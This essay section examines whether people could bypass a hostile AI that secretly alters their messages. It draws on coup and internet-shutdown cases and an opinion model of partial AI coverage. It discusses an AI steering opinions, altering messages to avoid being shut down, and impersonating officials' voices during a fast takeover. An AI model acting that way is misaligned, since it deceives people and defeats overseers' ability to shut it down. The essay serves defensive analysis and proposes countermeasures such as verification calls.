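Even if nobody notices an AI steering their communication, the steering can still fail if people also talk to one another in ways the AI doesn't control. The workers would have saved the warehouse strike if they had talked together in the canteen for ten minutes. Several governments and coup plotters have taken over one channel and then found people using another. These cases are the best evidence on whether people could get round a hostile AI intermediary, though in nearly all of them people knew something was wrong.

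### A video call and 86,000 mosques

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanks stopped traffic on the Istanbul bridges at about 10 p.m., and officers made a presenter at the state broadcaster read a statement claiming control of the country. But the plotters never controlled the internet or the phone networks (The Intercept, 2016). Just after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by FaceTime and asked people to take to the streets. Soldiers raided the channel's studios soon afterwards.

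The Turkish government also used mosques. According to Esen and Gumuscu (2017), the state's religious authority told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer that traditionally announces a funeral. Most of them did so repeatedly over their loudspeakers and called on people to defend the country. Loudspeakers are good at creating common knowledge because a whole street hears the same words at once, and no intermediary can give each household a different version.

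Many people had gone out before Erdoğan made the call that gets much of the credit. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, ruling-party officials met within 15 minutes of the first news. Within half an hour they had contacted 105,000 members by text message and social media, and a crowd kept tanks from leaving the local army base. In a survey in Istanbul, 57% of those who went out before the call were party members.

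The coup was also weak from the start. Mid-level officers led it, the top commanders refused to join, and the plotters never showed their faces, contrary to Singh's advice. A better-led coup might have survived the video call.

Most of the channels that helped defeat the plotters belonged to the government or its party, which had about ten million members, weekly neighbourhood meetings and its own messaging system. An opposition movement would have had far fewer such channels. Because an AI intermediary could handle text messages and social media posts, the loudspeakers and meetings are the more relevant precedent.

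### Egypt's shutdown and China's Instagram block

Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protests, the Egyptian government shut down the internet and mobile phone networks. By that evening the protests had overwhelmed the police. Keating's *How censorship can backfire* describes an article in which the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown had made the unrest worse. People who had ignored the protests now noticed that something was happening, and many had to leave home to get news or check on relatives. CBS News quotes Hassanpour as saying that this "forced more face-to-face communication". Cairo had eight gatherings in different parts of the city instead of one in Tahrir Square.

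He explains this with a threshold model, in which people respond to the share of their contacts who are protesting. Suppose a woman will join a protest if at least 20% of the people she hears from have joined. Online she hears from 100 people, of whom five are protesting, so she stays at home. When the network goes down, she hears only from the ten people in her building, and three of them are protesting. She now hears of fewer protesters, but they make up 30% of her contacts, so she joins. In a building where nobody is protesting, the shutdown would instead discourage people from joining.

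The crowds might have grown even without the blackout, because organisers had already planned protests for Friday 28 January, when many Egyptians would be gathering for midday prayers. MERIP's *Revolution and Counter Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011) quotes the organisers' request that people share their instructions by email or by hand because Facebook and Twitter were "under surveillance". Egypt is therefore good evidence that a blackout can fail to stop a planned protest, but weaker evidence that it makes one larger.

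China's block on Instagram allows a cleaner measurement, because anyone who posted from mainland China afterward had to be using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing site on 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, counted users whose posts carried a location in mainland China. The daily average in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% kept posting. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China.

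The VPNs also gave users access to websites that China had blocked for years. New users who had shown little interest in politics began to follow activists on Twitter and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who wanted their photos back also got uncensored news.

This is encouraging, but nearly half the users gave up, and those who continued had lost something they used every day. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt, and cite Roberts's finding that small obstacles work particularly well when people don't notice them. An assistant that weakens one promise a week would be gradual and subtle, so its users would have no reason to look for a way around it.

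### Satellite links and mesh networks in 2026

Governments are shutting down networks more often. The digital rights group Access Now documented nearly 2,000 shutdowns between 2016 and 2024, according to Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026). York's *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026) reports that the number in 2025 broke the record set in 2024.

When the Iranian government cut off the global internet during protests in 2019, it kept a domestic network running, and protesters organised in the chats of video games that the government allowed. The government seems to have learned from this failure. In January 2026 it shut down the domestic network too, at least temporarily, according to Exame's *A tática do governo do Irã para desligar a internet do país* (2026). Infobae's *El régimen de Irán restableció internet de forma controlada* (2026) reports that 98.5% of the country's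 internet traffic disappeared within 30 minutes.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was one of the few channels left during Iran's internet shutdown. The authorities jammed its signals, seized terminals and could imprison people for up to ten years for having one. *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink* (Van der Geest, 2026) puts the resulting data loss at about 30–80%. *Accès internet* (Noovo Info, 2026) reports Iran's claim that it neutralised Starlink during the protests, but some videos and eyewitness accounts still got out.

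Iran may be a case in which a blackout did suppress protest. *Iran's latest internet blackout extends to phones and Starlink* (Meng, Dainotti and Bischof, 2026) dates the protests from 30 December to 13 January, which would mean they ended five days after the blackout began. Global Voices reports that they lasted almost a month. But security forces also killed thousands of people (3,117 by the government's own count), and fear of being shot could by itself explain why the protests ended. The blackout made the killings harder to document, and an Iranian activist told reporters that it had prevented him from verifying information. People would also need to verify information if they suspected an AI of altering their messages.

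In July 2026, protesters in Delhi communicated without the internet. The authorities had suspended mobile internet around the main site of protests over leaked exam papers, and protesters turned to apps such as Bitchat and Bridgefy, according to Ullekh (2026), in *CJP Protests*. Bitchat uses a mesh network, in which nearby phones relay an encrypted message by Bluetooth until it arrives, so it needs no mobile tower or central server. According to Scroll.in's *Amid youth protests, Centre directs blocking of messaging app* (2026), Bitchat's developer said the government had ordered the app blocked.

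A mesh network works best in a crowd. The New Indian Express' *How Bluetooth messaging apps beat internet shutdowns during protests* points out that it covers only short distances and needs enough people nearby with the same app. If each hop covers 30 metres, a message needs at least 16 phones along the way to travel 500 metres. A chain of that many phones is easy to find in a packed square but unlikely between a warehouse and a drivers' depot at night.

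These channels also have their own gatekeepers. In 2025, Starlink disabled more than 2,500 terminals in Myanmar without a request from the government there, van der Geest reports. A satellite terminal can cost about $2,000, and VPNs are of little use in a complete shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Internet Shutdowns Becoming Routine for Authoritarian Regimes, Panel Says* (2026).

Satellites and mesh networks replace the connection between two phones, but they don't stop an AI assistant on either phone from altering messages. An assistant built into the keyboard can change a message before the phone sends it, and one that summarises notifications can change what the recipient reads. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the message only in transit. To get round such an assistant, people would have to switch it off at both ends or speak to each other.

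### How much coverage is enough

Unlike a blackout, an AI intermediary usually leaves other channels open, so people receive some altered messages and some unaltered ones. We can estimate the combined effect by extending the opinion model of Tsirtsis and colleagues. Their proof assumes that AI alters everyone's messages, and they examine partial adoption only in simulations, so the estimate below is illustrative and is not one of their results.

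Suppose that everyone pays equal attention to everyone else and that AI alters a share *c* of what each person hears, chosen at random. As before, *s* is stubbornness and *v* is the opinion the AI treats as neutral. The AI's pull, *p*, is how far it moves an opinion towards *v*, so it equals 1 − *m* in the earlier notation. If the average starting opinion is *x₀*, the average settles at

(s · x₀ + (1 − s) · c · p · v) / (s + (1 − s) · c · p)

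The earlier example had a stubbornness of 0.3, a pull of 0.2, a neutral point of 0.70 and a starting average of 0.45.

| Coverage | Final average | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.476 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.497 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.515 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.530 | 100% |

The average passes the midpoint at about 54% coverage. If everyone started at 0.45, the whole group would change sides at that point. In the earlier moderate group, with 60 people at 0.40 and 40 at 0.525, the 40 would change sides at about 26% coverage, but the 60 only at about 75%. The thresholds are also sensitive to stubbornness. The average passes the midpoint at 31% coverage with a stubbornness of 0.2, and at 83% with a stubbornness of 0.4.

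When the AI alters a quarter as many messages, it still has a third of the effect, because people it has influenced pass the bias on in messages it doesn't alter. Offline contact reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When two people talk over lunch, each hears what the other really thinks, but the AI may already have influenced those views.

Coverage in this model is a share of influence, which can differ greatly from a share of messages. Suppose a woman reads 95 messages a week that AI has altered and has five conversations in person. If each conversation influences her as much as 20 messages, AI affects 95% of her exchanges but only 95 of 195 units of influence, or 49%. Time-use surveys couldn't show how much influence a conversation has, because they record how long people talk and not how much they are swayed. On most questions people care about, a conversation with a friend probably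 influences them more than a post does.

### Whether rival AI systems offer a second view

Other companies' AI systems are also competing channels, but they limit one system's bias only if their own biases differ from it. Suppose one company's AI alters half of what people hear, and the other half arrives in one of three ways. The figures use the same model as before.

| How the other half arrives | Final average |
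|---|---|
| Unaltered, for example in person | 0.497 |
| Through a rival AI with the same bias | 0.530 |
| Through a rival AI with the opposite bias (neutral point 0.30) | 0.466 |

Two competing channels are no better than a monopoly if they have the same bias. A competing channel with the opposite bias helps more than unaltered conversation does, though the people whose messages it distorted would be little better off.

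Competing AI systems currently seem to have similar biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across five model families. Röttger and colleagues found that all three models in their study significantly distorted 18 of the 20 rated qualities in the same direction. They conclude that the distortions probably reflect AI writing assistance in general, more than any one company's choices. Someone who uses a second assistant to check a message from the first may therefore get the same slant from both.

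But these studies measured biases that nobody intended. A misaligned AI that altered messages to avoid being shut down would be pursuing its own goal, and a rival without that goal would have no reason to alter the same messages. A reader who got clearly different summaries of one warning from two assistants would at least know that something was wrong. Competition between providers could be a better defence against deliberate steering than against a shared accidental bias, as long as the systems don't cooperate or acquire similar goals from similar training.

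### What people bring to an offline conversation

Conversation in person is not fully independent of AI either. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of academic talks and podcasts. They found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers used words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", noticeably more often. Some speakers may have read from scripts written with AI's help, which would make the finding less surprising in the talks than in the podcasts.

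The spread of words like "delve" into speech suggests that AI can influence conversations where no AI is present, but it doesn't show that AI's opinions spread along with its vocabulary. The experiments in which biased suggestions changed writers' own views are more direct evidence that opinions could spread this way, though they didn't measure what participants later said in conversation.

Over decades, this limits how much offline contact can do against the gradual scenario. Talking in person corrects a drift only if some of the people there formed their views elsewhere, for example through their work, a local association or books written without AI. Suppose coverage stays at 25%, but each generation starts from the average where the last one settled. The average would rise from 0.45 to 0.476, then to just under 0.50, and the third generation would end past the midpoint, at 0.52, even though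 three quarters of what these people hear is unaltered. As in the earlier calculation, this requires the same bias to last for generations.

In a fast takeover, people need a way to find out within hours whether a message from a colleague is genuine, not views formed over a lifetime. Suppose seven officials have to confirm a shutdown order, and each call takes ten minutes. If one official calls the other six in turn, it takes an hour. If everyone who has been called also starts calling others, two people know after ten minutes, four after 20 and all seven after 30. Those 30 minutes would give an AI running at the speed of the hostile AI in *AI 2027* 25 hours of thinking time, though a week of committee meetings would give it far more.

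The calls help only if the officials can tell who is speaking. A capable AI could imitate a voice, and one that controlled the phone system could answer in a colleague's place. Officials could agree on code words in person beforehand, keep a printed list of numbers and, where possible, work in the same building. Without such precautions, the telephone might not be an independent channel here, though it was in the earlier example of the engineer's warning.

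### Whether people would switch in time

There is a good case that these limits are enough. A hostile AI would have to control nearly every channel that mattered, because people could use any one that still worked. The Turkish plotters failed to block a video call, and the Iranian government failed to stop every video even with jammers and prison sentences. Judging by replies on Reddit, people mostly answer each other without AI, and the few officials who could order a shutdown probably see one another regularly. Any interference with their communications strong enough to stop them would also give them a reason to meet in person.

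The counterargument is that people use other channels only once they suspect something. As the Open Technology Fund points out, Chinese Instagram users could have installed a VPN long before the block, but most of those who installed one did so only after they lost Instagram. The warehouse workers could have phoned one another at any time that weekend, but they didn't, because each group thought it already knew what the others had decided.

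An experiment in China supports this reply. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave people free access to the uncensored internet and tracked them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead them to look for politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, and the increase lasted after the encouragement ended. The SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* concludes that censorship works partly by suppressing people's demand for information.

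A crisis can create demand for ways around censorship even without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that more people got around censorship during the pandemic. This is mildly encouraging for the fast scenario, in which officials would probably be looking for information from every direction, but it doesn't help with a slow drift that never feels like a crisis.

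The reply is weaker when people already meet for other reasons. Turkey's ruling party held weekly neighbourhood meetings without expecting a coup, so its members already knew each other when it needed them. If the three groups of warehouse workers had eaten lunch together every Friday, the altered emails wouldn't have mattered, even if nobody had suspected them. Such habits are probably a more dependable limit than an emergency channel that people have to remember to use, but they could gradually disappear as AI makes it easier to settle things without meeting.

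An organisation could create such a habit deliberately by having staff telephone the senders of a random 5% of important messages to check that what arrived matches what was sent. If an AI altered 20 important messages, the calls would have a 64% chance of catching at least one. If it altered only one, the chance would be 5%, so staff should call to check every order to shut a system down or to delay doing so.
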